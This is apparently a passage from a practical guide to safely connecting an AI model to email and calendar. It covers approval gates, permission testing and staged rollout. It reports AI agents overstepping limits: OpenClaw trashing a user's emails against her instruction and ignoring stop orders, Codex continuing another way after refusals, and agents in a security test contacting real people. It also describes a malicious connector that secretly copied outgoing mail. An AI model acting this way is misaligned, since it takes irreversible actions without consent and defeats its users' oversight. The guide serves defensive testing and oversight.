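You asked     "move Thursday's meeting and tell everyone"
Undo          Impossible after sending
```

The consultant can now see that the assistant took "everyone" to mean the thread rather than the guests. The request should show full addresses, because two people can share a name and anyone can choose a misleading one. It should also include the quoted messages, which might contain the fee dispute. The consultant needs to be able to open any attachments, because a file name such as "budget-final" doesn't show which client's budget is inside.

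For a calendar change, the request should show the old and new times, the calendar and who will get a notice. It should also say whether the consultant can undo the change. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because practitioners judged deletions partly by whether they could recover the files. A request that says "this deletes the message permanently" needs more care than one that says "you can restore this message for 30 days."

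Repeating the user's own words helps the consultant compare the action with the task. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants picked the data they thought a task needed and then answered 20 permission questions, five of which included unnecessary data. They agreed to share the unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't.

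The lower figure suggests that a request should explain why the task needs the data, although people who spot unnecessary data may just be more careful in general. Every permission question in the study already included a general warning that the assistant might collect too much, which evidently wasn't enough.

Ordinary code should fill in the approval request from the tool call that the gate is holding. If the model writes the description, the consultant might approve "a short note to the guests" while the call contains 11 addresses. *Janus* (2026) describes a system for controlling and recording agents' actions. In its loan example, a simulated reviewer approved everything, but a fixed check refused every loan whose declared amount was over the limit, 20 in one case and 21 in another. The system still paid seven loans whose amounts the model had understated, because it didn't compare the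 declared amount with the original request.

A reviewing model could add a warning such as "You didn't ask for this". But in Yan's study, the model referred 3 of the 11 required actions to the user along with all the overreach. At that rate, the consultant would get about ten false warnings and two correct ones a day, and would probably learn to ignore them. "7 people are not on the invitation" is a better warning because code can check that it's true before showing it.

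### Requests with several actions, and what "deny" covers

Moving the meeting and emailing the guests belong in one request, because doing only one would confuse people. In *Proactivity-Gym*, a simulated environment described in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), each request contains an explicit list of actions. If several actions need approval together, an incomplete list gets no permission for any of them. A mail assistant with the same rule would hold the updated invitation until the consultant had approved the email too.

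Unrelated actions should each need their own approval. If one button approves 15 replies, the consultant can't reject one without rejecting the rest, and may approve it to save time.

"Deny" can also mean more than one thing. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the assistant to find another way, but doing so can defeat the purpose of a refusal. For example, if the consultant rejects an email to the seven extra people, the assistant might add them to the calendar invitation instead.

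A request could therefore offer two refusals, "Don't send this email" and "Don't contact these people about the meeting". The second works only if the gate blocks both email and invitations to those people's addresses until the task ends.

### Tie each approval to what the person saw

To make sure that it runs only the call the consultant approved, the gate can store that exact call and calculate a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recipients, text or attachments. Before running the call, it checks:

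```
run the call only if
    its fingerprint matches the call the person approved
    the approval has not been used before
    the approval has not expired
    the approval came through a channel the assistant cannot operate
```

Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, recommends most of these conditions in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In his example, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. Her approval covers one request for one dashboard and can be used only once. Any change requires a new confirmation.

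Making each approval single-use stops the assistant from sending the same message again next week. Single-use approvals also need a rule for lost connections, because the software may retry if the provider sends the email but its response never arrives. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the result of the original request instead of creating a second one.

Approvals should expire because circumstances change. The consultant might approve moving a meeting to Friday at 10:00 a.m. and get another invitation for that time by lunch. An approval for a calendar change could expire after an hour, and the connector should check the slot again before moving the meeting. Some products keep permissions much longer. Michael and Roesner found that old Claude Cowork sessions kept the file permissions users had given them, and regained them when reopened. They found no way to revoke these permissions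 within the app.

The assistant must also be unable to approve its own requests. The draft that Claude created under "Needs approval" shows that a setting's name doesn't guarantee this. An assistant that controls the consultant's browser might click "Allow" itself, and one that can read the mailbox and open links could approve requests sent as email links. For higher-risk actions, Vuppala suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device) or a biometric check. The consultant could confirm on a phone the assistant can't access.

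Finally, the gate should rely on the recorded decision, not on the conversation around it. In *Proactivity-Gym*, fixed code first decides which listed actions to approve, and a model then writes the simulated user's reply. The environment checks permission against the recorded decision, so the reply can't widen what was approved. The same should apply when a real user approves an email and adds "great, do this for the other meetings too". The assistant can prepare the other emails, but each one needs its own approval.

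These features have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recipient, amount or data in plain words | Yan used this in every design, and people still approved 40–67% of the overreach requests. No comparison without it. |
| Full text, quoted messages and attachments | Reasoned only |
| The user's own words beside the action | Reasoned, with indirect support from Wu and colleagues |
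| Whether the user can undo the action | Practitioners say it matters to them. No test of its effect on decisions. |
| Approval tied to the exact proposal | Built into the system in *Janus*. No test with people. |
| Permission taken from the recorded decision | Built into *Proactivity-Gym*, which uses simulated users |
| Single use, expiry and proof from a separate device | Reasoned in Vuppala's column |
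| Separate refusals for an action and an approach | Salerno and colleagues recommend it. No test. |

Developers can test directly, without a user study, whether the features that tie an approval to one call block altered or repeated calls. Whether fuller requests help people make better decisions remains an open question. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because short and clear descriptions did not stop participants from approving overreach.

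### Ask about everything, or ask less often?

Yan's results seem to favour asking about everything, because that design blocked the most overreach. Some experienced users also prefer it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused to give blanket permission and wanted to decide each time. In Yan's study, standing rules cut requests by 40%, but the difference in total time, including writing the rules, was too uncertain to count as a saving.

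The main reason to ask for approval less often is that people may become less careful over time, and a third of the surveyed practitioners admit they already have. Wu and colleagues argue that agents need so many pieces of data that constant questions would defeat the purpose of automation.

To reduce the number of questions, Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's answers. Their system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and some personal details, such as age and attitude to privacy. It adds recommendations from collaborative filtering, the technique that suggests films by finding people with similar tastes. The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants:

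| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the person | 66.9% |
| Decisions from 1–4 earlier tasks | 77.7% |
| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% |
| Only predictions made with high confidence | 94.4%, covering 25.9% of requests |

With all the earlier decisions, the system would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people refused. Without earlier decisions, it was right slightly less often than a program that always predicted "yes" would have been, because people allowed 69% of the requests.

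If the high-confidence figures applied to the consultant's 3,750 yearly requests, the system would answer about 970 and get about 54 wrong, counting both false approvals and false refusals. But the study covered sharing data, not sending email or accepting invitations. It also tested only decisions that people had marked "always" or "never". For work email, 62% of participants' answers applied to one occasion only. The accuracy figures exclude these decisions, which are probably harder.

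A more serious problem with learning from clicks is that a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person chose, even if they chose badly. Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a preference. A system trained on a tired consultant's approvals could learn to approve everything and would still score well.

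Some requests also depend on facts that only the user knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), about a system unrelated to the loan example of the same name, describes a stranger who emails to ask for details of a family reunion. Earlier decisions about other people won't show whether the sender is a relative.

Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design performed best in every scenario. Yan notes that one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which sometimes fitted the first case but not a later one. Simulated users can show how fatigue would affect each design, but researchers have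 to assume how quickly people tire.

The number of requests may matter less than both sides suggest, at least in the short run. Under automated review, Yan's participants got 10 requests instead of 18, and seven of the 10 were overreach. They had more reason to be suspicious, yet they approved slightly more overreach than people who judged all 18. So a developer can't assume that users will judge requests more carefully when they get fewer of them.

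Asking for approval less often can also let through mistakes that a person would have seen. Suppose the consultant reviews 15 actions a day instead of 40, and a quarter of the overreach falls among the 25 that now run without approval. The consultant would then see 1.5 overreach actions a day instead of 2, and would need to catch a demanding 80% of them to stop as many as before, if the earlier catch rate was 60%. Asking less often is still worthwhile if the mistakes that go unseen are misfiled newsletters, which do little harm and are easy to fix.

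The consultant should therefore reduce the number of approval requests by making more decisions in advance, but only where a fixed answer is acceptable. "Never" rules work well for private information. In Yan's study, such a rule would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". The consultant can forbid the assistant to read the folder with medical letters and let it label newsletters without asking. Yan suggests that the screen for choosing a rule should preview the requests that "ask" would produce, and that reversible actions could run after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Both ideas are plausible, but Yan didn't test them.

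If the consultant always approves replies to Anna, the assistant can propose a rule that lets it send them without approval. It should do so outside the daily queue and list last month's messages to her, so the consultant can judge what the rule would have let through. The consultant might then allow replies about scheduling but still require approval for messages about fees. The consultant can answer the remaining requests in two sittings a day, with time to read each one in full, and leave any unread reply unsent.

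## Test the connections and controls before activation

Even when approval requests are clear, the assistant may be working in the wrong mailbox, or the "Deny" button may not block anything. The consultant can find such faults before activation by running a fixed series of tests, mostly in a spare account. They should check each result in Gmail or Google Calendar rather than rely on the assistant's own report, since the model under test produces that report. They should also pair each action that should be blocked with a similar one that should succeed, because a broken connection blocks every action and can look like a working control.

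### Set up a test account that cannot reach real people

The consultant opens a new Google account and fills it with about 200 invented messages and a few meetings. Copying real mail would be quicker, but the copies would contain clients' addresses, and the assistant might email those clients. The consultant also needs two addresses of their own, one to play a guest and one to play an outsider. Everyone else in the invented mail has an address at `example.com`, a domain that internet standards reserve for examples, so nobody receives what the assistant sends there.

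The test connection gets `gmail.modify` and `calendar.events.owned`, although the real account will start with read-only permissions. The consultant may want the broader permissions later, and testing the approval gate requires a token that permits the action. With a read-only token, Google would block an email even if the gate failed, so a broken gate would pass the test.

The model can still write to a real address that it guessed or found on the web. A developer can guard against this with a proxy that forwards a call only if every recipient is one of the test addresses. To check the proxy without involving the model, the developer runs a short script that tries to send an email and a calendar invitation to the outsider, whose address isn't on the list. Neither should arrive. If only the invitation arrives, the proxy is checking email recipients but not calendar invitees. The script then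 sends both to the guest's address, where both should arrive.

Someone using a finished product usually has no proxy, so they should stay at the screen during these tests and check every recipient before approving anything. An assistant with a browser can also reach strangers through contact forms and comments. The test setup should therefore have no browser, or one that loads only chosen sites, and no saved logins, bank cards, real contacts or tokens for the real account. In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute targeted real people over internet access that the testers had deliberately left on. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect it.

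### Confirm the account, mailbox and calendar

ChatGPT can connect to several Google accounts at once, and since September 17 users on all plans have been able to connect multiple accounts to other plugins too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A consultant using a work and a private account in the same conversation could ask for "my latest invoice" and get one from the wrong account.

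Markers can catch this. The consultant emails the phrase "walrus 88" to the work mailbox and "heron 41" to the private one. In the family calendar, they block out 6:10 to 6:25 on a Sunday morning under the title "otter 17". They then connect the real work account with `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events.freebusy` and ask four questions:

| Request | Expected answer | What another answer means |
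|---|---|---|
| Find "walrus 88" | One message in the work mailbox | The connection leads to the wrong account, or the search missed the message |
| Find "heron 41" | Nothing | The assistant can also read the private mailbox |
| Am I free on Sunday at 6:10? | Busy until 6:25 | The assistant can't see the family calendar and could double-book |
| What am I doing then? | It can't tell | The assistant can read family events in full |

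If a search finds nothing, the consultant should try again. OpenAI warns that broad Outlook searches can return incomplete results, and advises using a distinctive subject and a narrow date range. Failing to find "heron 41" therefore doesn't prove that the assistant can't access the private mailbox, so the consultant should also check the list of connected accounts in the assistant's settings.

If both accounts have to stay connected, the consultant can ask "What is my latest message?" without naming an account. A good answer states which account the message came from. If the answer doesn't, the consultant has to name the account in every request, as OpenAI suggests for apps that support more than one account.

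The work and private accounts need separate tests. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can have a different approval setting for each connection, and reconnecting one account does not automatically update the others. If the consultant narrows the permissions on the work account, the private account may keep its broader ones.

### Compare the scopes, then attempt something forbidden

When Google issues a token, it also returns a list of the scopes the token covers. Google tells developers to compare this list with the scopes their features need. For a safety test, the developer looks for differences in both directions:

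```
missing = scopes the connector requested but Google did not grant
extra   = scopes Google granted but the connector did not request
```

Scopes are usually missing because the user refused them. When an app requests several permissions, the consent screen may let the user tick only some of them. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* warns developers not to assume that the user granted everything. The developer can test this by connecting once with the calendar box unticked. The assistant should switch off its calendar features and explain why. It fails the test if it treats the missing permission as an empty calendar and answers "You have no meetings on Thursday".

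Google recommends a personal account for this test, because some trusted apps in company accounts don't show the new screen. ChatGPT requires every Google permission it requests, so it should prompt the user to try again.

Extra scopes are more dangerous than missing ones. Google's sample code switches on an option that adds scopes the user granted earlier to each new token. If the consultant once let a connector send email and later reconnects it as read-only, the new token may still permit sending. To clear the old grant, the consultant should revoke the connector's access at Google before reconnecting it. Some differences between the requested and granted scopes are harmless, because Google may return a different name for the same access.

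Companies that use Microsoft accounts with ChatGPT should check in Microsoft Entra which permissions ChatGPT has. In ChatGPT's settings, "Approved" means only that the permission was part of the last successful approval made through ChatGPT. An administrator may have changed the permissions at Microsoft since then.

Next, the developer confirms that Google enforces the limits by testing the three actions the consultant decided never to allow: permanently deleting a message, creating a forwarding rule and sharing a calendar. The developer sends each call directly to Google with the test account's token, and Google should refuse it for lack of permission. A permitted call immediately afterwards, such as listing the mailbox's labels, should succeed. If both calls fail, the token may have expired, so the refusal isn't evidence that the scopes block the action.

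Users of a finished product generally can't send calls to Google directly, so they have to ask the assistant to make them. If the assistant declines, no call reaches Google and its limits remain untested. To confirm that Google enforces a limit, the activity record would have to show an attempted call and Google's refusal. If it doesn't, the permissions listed in the Google account's settings are better evidence than anything the assistant says.

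The consultant tries to send an email from the real account to their own address. Google should block it. If the message arrives, the connection's permissions are too broad, but nobody else has seen the message.

### Send a message, save a draft and create an event

In the test account, the assistant emails a marked message to the account's own address. The inbox should receive one copy from the right sender. A duplicate suggests that the connector retries without checking whether the first attempt succeeded. The consultant then opens the copy in the Sent folder and checks the full list of recipients, including blind copies. If the list includes an address nobody asked for, they should disconnect the connector at once.

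Sending a message to oneself doesn't test how the assistant handles groups, so the consultant asks it to reply only to the guest in a thread that also includes the outsider. If the outsider gets a copy, the assistant or connector is wrongly using "reply all".

To test drafting, the consultant asks the assistant to draft a message with two recipients, an accented name and an attachment, then to read the saved draft back. Gmail should contain one draft with the same details, and the Sent folder should contain nothing new. If the assistant reads back the right details but the draft in Gmail is wrong, the model has probably repeated its earlier text without opening the saved draft. The consultant should run this test under the strictest approval setting, since Claude sometimes created drafts without asking under "Needs approval".

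Calendar errors often appear when the clocks change. Suppose the consultant is in London and has a weekly call at 15:00 with a client in New York. In 2027, American clocks change on March 14 and British clocks on March 28. The consultant asks for a repeating event that covers both dates and checks it in Google Calendar:

| Thursday | Correct time in London | Correct time in New York | London time if the connector ignores clock changes |
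|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | 15:00 | 10:00 | 15:00 |
| March 18 | 15:00 | 11:00 | 15:00 |
| April 1 | 15:00 | 10:00 | **16:00** |

A test event scheduled for next week would not reveal this fault. On Outlook, ChatGPT needs the `MailboxSettings.Read` permission to answer in the user's time zone. If the consultant withheld that permission, they should state the time zone in each request.

The last function test checks whether guests are notified of changes. The consultant invites the guest address, moves the event and then cancels it, checking the guest's inbox after each step because the connector may handle notices differently for each. Each result should match the notice details in the approval request. If no notice of the move arrives, a real client could turn up at the old time. If the guest receives a notice that wasn't in the request, the consultant can't rely on the request to show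 who will be affected.

### Check what happens when a connection expires

A connection can pass every test and still fail a week later. If the failure produces no error, the assistant may keep writing confident summaries from old data.

| What ends | When | What the connector notices |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Usually after about an hour | An error, until it gets a new one with the refresh token |
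| Refresh token for an app that Google lists as in "Testing" | After seven days | An error at the next renewal |
| An app's oldest refresh token for an account | When the app exceeds its limit of 100 for that account | An error, with no advance warning |
| Tokens for Gmail | When the user changes the Google password | An error |
| Gmail's change notifications | Seven days after the last renewal | **Nothing** |

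Gmail can notify a connector whenever the mailbox changes, so the connector doesn't have to keep checking. According to Google's *Push Notifications*, the connector must renew this service at least every seven days, and Google recommends renewing it daily. Nylas warns that if a renewal is late, notifications stop without an error. Even with timely renewals, notifications sometimes arrive late or get lost.

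A developer can simulate a lapse without waiting a week by using Gmail's `stop` call, which ends notifications within a few minutes. The developer makes this call on the test account and then sends that account a marked message. When notifications stop, a well-built connector asks Gmail for all changes since its last check. If the marked message never appears in a summary, the connector depends on notifications alone. After a long gap, Gmail rejects the request for recent changes, and the connector has to synchronise the whole mailbox again. The developer can test this by requesting changes from a very old starting point.

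The length of silence that should trigger a check depends on how often the mailbox normally receives mail. If the consultant receives 120 messages over a ten-hour day, one arrives every five minutes on average, so a connector that checked after an hour of silence during the working day would catch a lapse quickly and make few unnecessary requests.

The assistant's own actions can also trigger notifications. Google warns that this can start a loop, and that it drops notifications above one per second. The consultant can test for both problems by having the assistant archive 30 messages at once. The assistant should process each message once and then stop.

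To test expired tokens, the consultant changes the test account's password. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, apps that use mail scopes then lose access until the user authorises them again. The assistant should report that it can't reach the mailbox. If it still produces a summary of "today's mail", it is working from stored data. Google's page doesn't list calendar scopes, so a separate calendar connection might keep working, leaving the assistant with access to the calendar but not the mailbox. Tools built with Apps Script, Google's scripting system, keep their mail access after a password change, so changing the password isn't a reliable way to stop an assistant.

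The "Testing" refresh token and the notification service both expire after seven days, so a shorter trial can't reveal either problem. The consultant should leave the test connection running for at least eight days and then send another marked message. After activation, each summary should show when the connector last read the mailbox successfully. Ordinary code should supply that time, because the model can't detect that an update failed to arrive.

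### Try a denial, a request left unanswered and the stop control

The consultant first has to select the setting they plan to use. ChatGPT's default for plugins is "Allow low-risk actions", so someone who has never opened the settings may not be testing what they think. They then ask the assistant to send three emails to the guest address:

1. They approve "Test A", which should arrive. If it doesn't, the next two tests prove nothing.
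2. They deny "Test B". It shouldn't appear in the guest's inbox or the Sent folder, and the assistant shouldn't send the same news in a calendar invitation.
3. They leave the request for "Test C" unanswered, close the laptop and check the next morning. The message should still be unsent.

If "Test B" goes out, the gate notifies the consultant but doesn't block the message, and the consultant should not activate sending. If "Test C" goes out, the gate counts no response as approval. If ChatGPT refuses to send the message and never asks for approval, as OpenAI says it may, the test doesn't show whether the "Deny" button works.

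Testing an unanswered approval request matters most for tasks that start on their own. OpenAI says that ChatGPT tasks triggered by a new Gmail message pause at any action that requires approval until the user reviews it. To check this, the consultant has a question sent from the guest address while nobody is at the computer. The reply should be waiting for approval and should not have reached the guest's inbox.

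How many times to repeat a test depends on whether code or a model decides to hold a call. Code that always holds a type of call should behave the same way each time, so a few attempts are enough. A model may let only some of those calls through, so passing a few tests is weak evidence that it works. If failures are independent, a gate that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row. It takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%. For any setting in which a model can decide not to ask first, the consultant should try about 30 requests with varied wording, though even 30 passes can't rule out rarer failures.

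To test the stop control, the consultant asks the assistant to label the 200 invented messages one at a time. Partway through, they shut the laptop and use a phone disconnected from the home Wi-Fi to revoke the connector's access in their Google account. They count the labelled messages immediately and again five minutes later. The number should rise by one or two at most. If it keeps rising, the assistant has another way into the account, or the consultant has closed only the chat.

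It also helps to record how long it takes to stop the assistant. If the assistant labels one message a second and the consultant needs 90 seconds to sign in and find the right page, it will label 90 more messages in that time. A shortcut on the phone may save most of the delay. If the login needs a code from the laptop, the consultant couldn't use the stop control away from the desk.

Some controls that appear to stop the assistant leave its access in place. Changing ChatGPT's permission level doesn't disconnect the account, and disconnecting one account leaves the others active. ChatGPT's cloud browser may stay signed in to a website for later tasks. If the consultant has used it for webmail, they need to sign it out separately and repeat the labelling test through the browser.

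### A tool's description does not prove what the tool does

The connector's maker writes each tool's name, description and input format. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether these fully describe what the tool does. For example, the code behind a tool called `save_draft` could send the message.

Some permission systems rely on these descriptions to decide which of the user's rules apply. Yan built one and tested it with descriptions that weren't deliberately misleading. From 538 tools in 36 connectors, Yan chose 120, including many that were ambiguous or could do serious damage. Three people labelled what each tool could do, such as read, send or delete. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the tools from the same text. On the 100 tools Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the three people's complete set of labels 69% of the time and their main label 90% of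 the time.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan referred low-confidence cases to the user, the share of tools that should have been stopped but could run without review fell to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Referral helped only a little because the model's confidence score fell below the threshold for only 3 of the 120 tools.

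If a connector had five tools that could send messages, and each had an independent 14% chance of being missed, a "never send" rule would block all five less than half the time. An ordinary mail connector may do better, since Yan deliberately picked difficult tools. But when the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels changed for five of them. Reclassifying the tools could therefore stop a rule from covering one it had previously blocked.

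Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It uses only a tool's general description, not the details of each call, so it can't distinguish harmless from harmful uses of the same tool. For one mailbox, classifying the tools by hand is manageable. The consultant or developer runs each tool once in the test account, checks what changed and assigns the rule. A tool that can either label or delete messages gets the stricter rule.

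Running every tool once can miss harmful code added in a later version. This happened with postmark-mcp, a connector for sending email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, under the same name as Postmark's genuine connector. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and that the developer built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, 2025, sent a blind copy of outgoing mail to an outside address. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on September 26.

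Koi, the security company that found the malicious code, says it was a single added line and that nothing else changed. A classifier that checks tool descriptions would have had no basis for treating the new version differently. An approval gate wouldn't have helped either, because the connector would have added the second recipient after the user approved a message to one client. The assistant would then have received the usual report that the message had gone out. Checking the full list of recipients in Postmark's sending log would have exposed the copy, but only if somebody repeated the check after the update.

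Koi guesses that about 300 organisations used the package and leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the real number could be much lower. Koi also sells software that screens such packages. Its account of the code doesn't depend on the estimate, and Postmark's statement and the malware record both confirm that the package secretly copied emails.

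### Pin the version and test again after updates

A developer who runs a connector can pin its version, which means telling the software to install one exact release. In an npm project, a single character makes the difference:

```
"mail-connector": "^1.0.15"    may install 1.0.16 or any later 1.x release
"mail-connector": "1.0.15"     installs only 1.0.15
```

The project should also keep a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package the connector depends on. Otherwise, a pinned connector could still load a changed package.

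Pinning delays security fixes and can keep a bad version in place. When the developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, the copies people had already installed remained. A sensible compromise is to hold routine updates for two weeks, then install them in the test account and repeat the tests before updating the real connection. Two weeks would have been long enough for the warning about postmark-mcp to appear. Urgent security fixes should go through the tests the same day.

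Connectors that run on the maker's servers can change without the user installing anything. Companies that use ChatGPT's Outlook apps can automatically enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them all. They should keep new actions disabled until someone has tested them. Administrators can approve Microsoft permissions for "upcoming" actions, so a new action may already have the access it needs. Individuals can save the list of tools, compare it with the current list each month and resend the marked message. Comparing the lists reveals new tools but not changes to the code behind existing ones.

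Limits outside the connector also reduce the damage a malicious connector can do. With a read-only token, it can't send email through Gmail, but it can upload what it reads to another server. A developer can block such uploads by allowing the connector to contact only Google's servers. A connector with permission to send email could still leak messages through blind copies, because those also go through Google's servers. The proxy that checks recipients would have to check the final request to Google, since the connector could add blind copies after an earlier check.

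### The consultant's completed checklist

Suppose a developer has set up the connector for the consultant, and they run the tests together. A failure in steps 1–5 or 10–13 blocks activation altogether, while a failure in steps 6–9 blocks only the affected function until someone fixes the problem and repeats the test. The results below are invented to show what a completed checklist might look like.

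| Step | Expected result | Result and response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send an email and an invitation to the outsider from a script | Neither arrives | **Failed:** the invitation arrived. The developer added calendar guests to the proxy's check, and the repeat passed. |
| 2. Look for the markers on the real account | Work message found, private message not found, family event shown only as "busy" | Passed |
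| 3. Compare the scopes on the real account | Only `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events.freebusy` | **Failed:** the token still had `gmail.modify` from an earlier trial. The consultant revoked access and reconnected, and the repeat passed. |
| 4. Try to send a message to oneself from the real account | Google refuses, and a read straight afterwards works | Passed |
| 5. Try permanent deletion, a forwarding rule and calendar sharing on the test account | Google refuses all three, and a permitted call works | Passed |
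| 6. Send a marked message and save a draft | One message with no extra recipients, and one correct draft | Passed |
| 7. Create a weekly event from March 11 to April 1 | 15:00 in London every week | **Failed:** 16:00 on April 1. The developer corrected the time zone, and the repeat passed. |
| 8. Create, move and cancel an event with the guest | Notices match the approval requests | Passed |
| 9. Stop notifications, change the password, and send a marker on day eight | The assistant finds both markers and reports the lost connection | **Failed:** it missed the first marker. The connector now checks the mailbox after an hour of silence, and the repeat passed. |
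| 10. Approve one email, deny one and leave one overnight | Only the approved email arrives | Passed. Code holds every send, so three rounds were enough. |
| 11. Withdraw access by phone during a labelling job | Labelling stops almost at once | Passed: one more label after access ended. Signing in took 70 seconds, so the consultant saved a shortcut. |
| 12. Run every tool and compare its effects with its label | No unexpected changes | **Failed:** `manage_message` can also delete. The developer removed it and left a tool that only applies labels. |
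| 13. Pin the connector and its components | A restart installs the same versions | Passed. The next routine update waits two weeks and then goes through steps 1–12. |

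## Move from a test account to the real one in stages

The consultant's checklist confirms that the assistant is connected to the right accounts and that "Deny" blocks a message. But the test account held only 200 invented messages, so the checklist can't show how well the assistant will handle 120 real ones a day for months. The consultant can learn that only by letting it work on real mail. The safest way is to add one permission at a time and wait until the assistant has a good record with it before adding the next. A widely reported accident in February 2026 followed a much larger step.

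### Summer Yue's two inboxes

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, her "toy inbox". She then started using it on her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says she told it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

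The real inbox was far larger, and OpenClaw started moving messages to the trash without asking. A screenshot Yue posted of the conversation shows commands with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but OpenClaw kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process.

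According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of her three orders was that word alone. If the readers are right, OpenClaw had a stop control, but it depended on wording that a person in a panic might not use.

Reports differ on how many emails she lost. The posts that Willison quotes give no number. The closest to a count is in a message Yue shared, in which OpenClaw said it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That figure combines trashed and archived emails, and it comes from a model's account of its own behaviour. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted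 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* gives "thousands", and Gizmodo reports that she lost her entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened. The best-supported account is that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages. "Deleted" may overstate the loss, because Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

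### How compaction can drop a rule

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the conversation and every email the assistant has opened. When it is nearly full, many assistants use context compaction, which replaces the older text with a short summary:

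```
before   "don't action until I tell you to" + hundreds of emails + latest results
after    short summary of the older text + latest results
```

The summary has to leave out almost everything, so a seven-word instruction among hundreds of emails is easily lost. Yue says hers was lost this way. Other OpenClaw users have reported losing days of context in the same way, according to the Daily Star. Other assistants also use compaction. Anthropic added it to Claude in November 2025 so that long chats could continue past the limit.

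A small test inbox may never trigger it. In February 2026, ChatGPT's Thinking mode accepted 128,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI. If a real message with its quoted thread takes about 1,000 tokens, 128 messages fill that space, which is about one day of the consultant's mail. If the invented messages take about 150 tokens each, all 200 fit easily, at 30,000 tokens. Newer models often have larger windows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered one million tokens in a test version that same month, enough for about 1,000 real messages, but the consultant would have 1,200 waiting after a two-week holiday.

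Compaction may not fully explain Yue's accident. Before it happened, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files. She said she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have skipped her last instruction and gone back to her instructions for the toy inbox.

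When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This doesn't show whether the instruction had been missing, because her question had just restated the rule and the model could have based its answer on that.

OpenClaw then wrote the rule into its memory file and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Tom's Hardware reports that the contents of this file survive compaction, which makes it a better place for an instruction than the chat. But an instruction in the file still can't replace a limit enforced outside the model.

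### What 300 clean actions prove

Yue had weeks of good results, and it's natural to ask how many would have been enough. Suppose the assistant gets each action wrong with probability *p*, and that errors are independent. The chance of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
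p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the assistant would complete *n* actions without an error less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an upper limit with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three. After 300 actions without an error, the consultant can put the error rate below 1% at that confidence level. At 40 actions a day, that takes seven and a half days.

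An error rate of 1% still means two errors in a five-day week, or nearly three if the assistant also works at weekends. Lower rates take much longer to establish:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at 40 a day | Time at 15 a day | Errors still possible in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | 1.5 days | 4 days | 500 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 7.5 days | 20 days | 100 |
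| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 75 days | 200 days | 10 |
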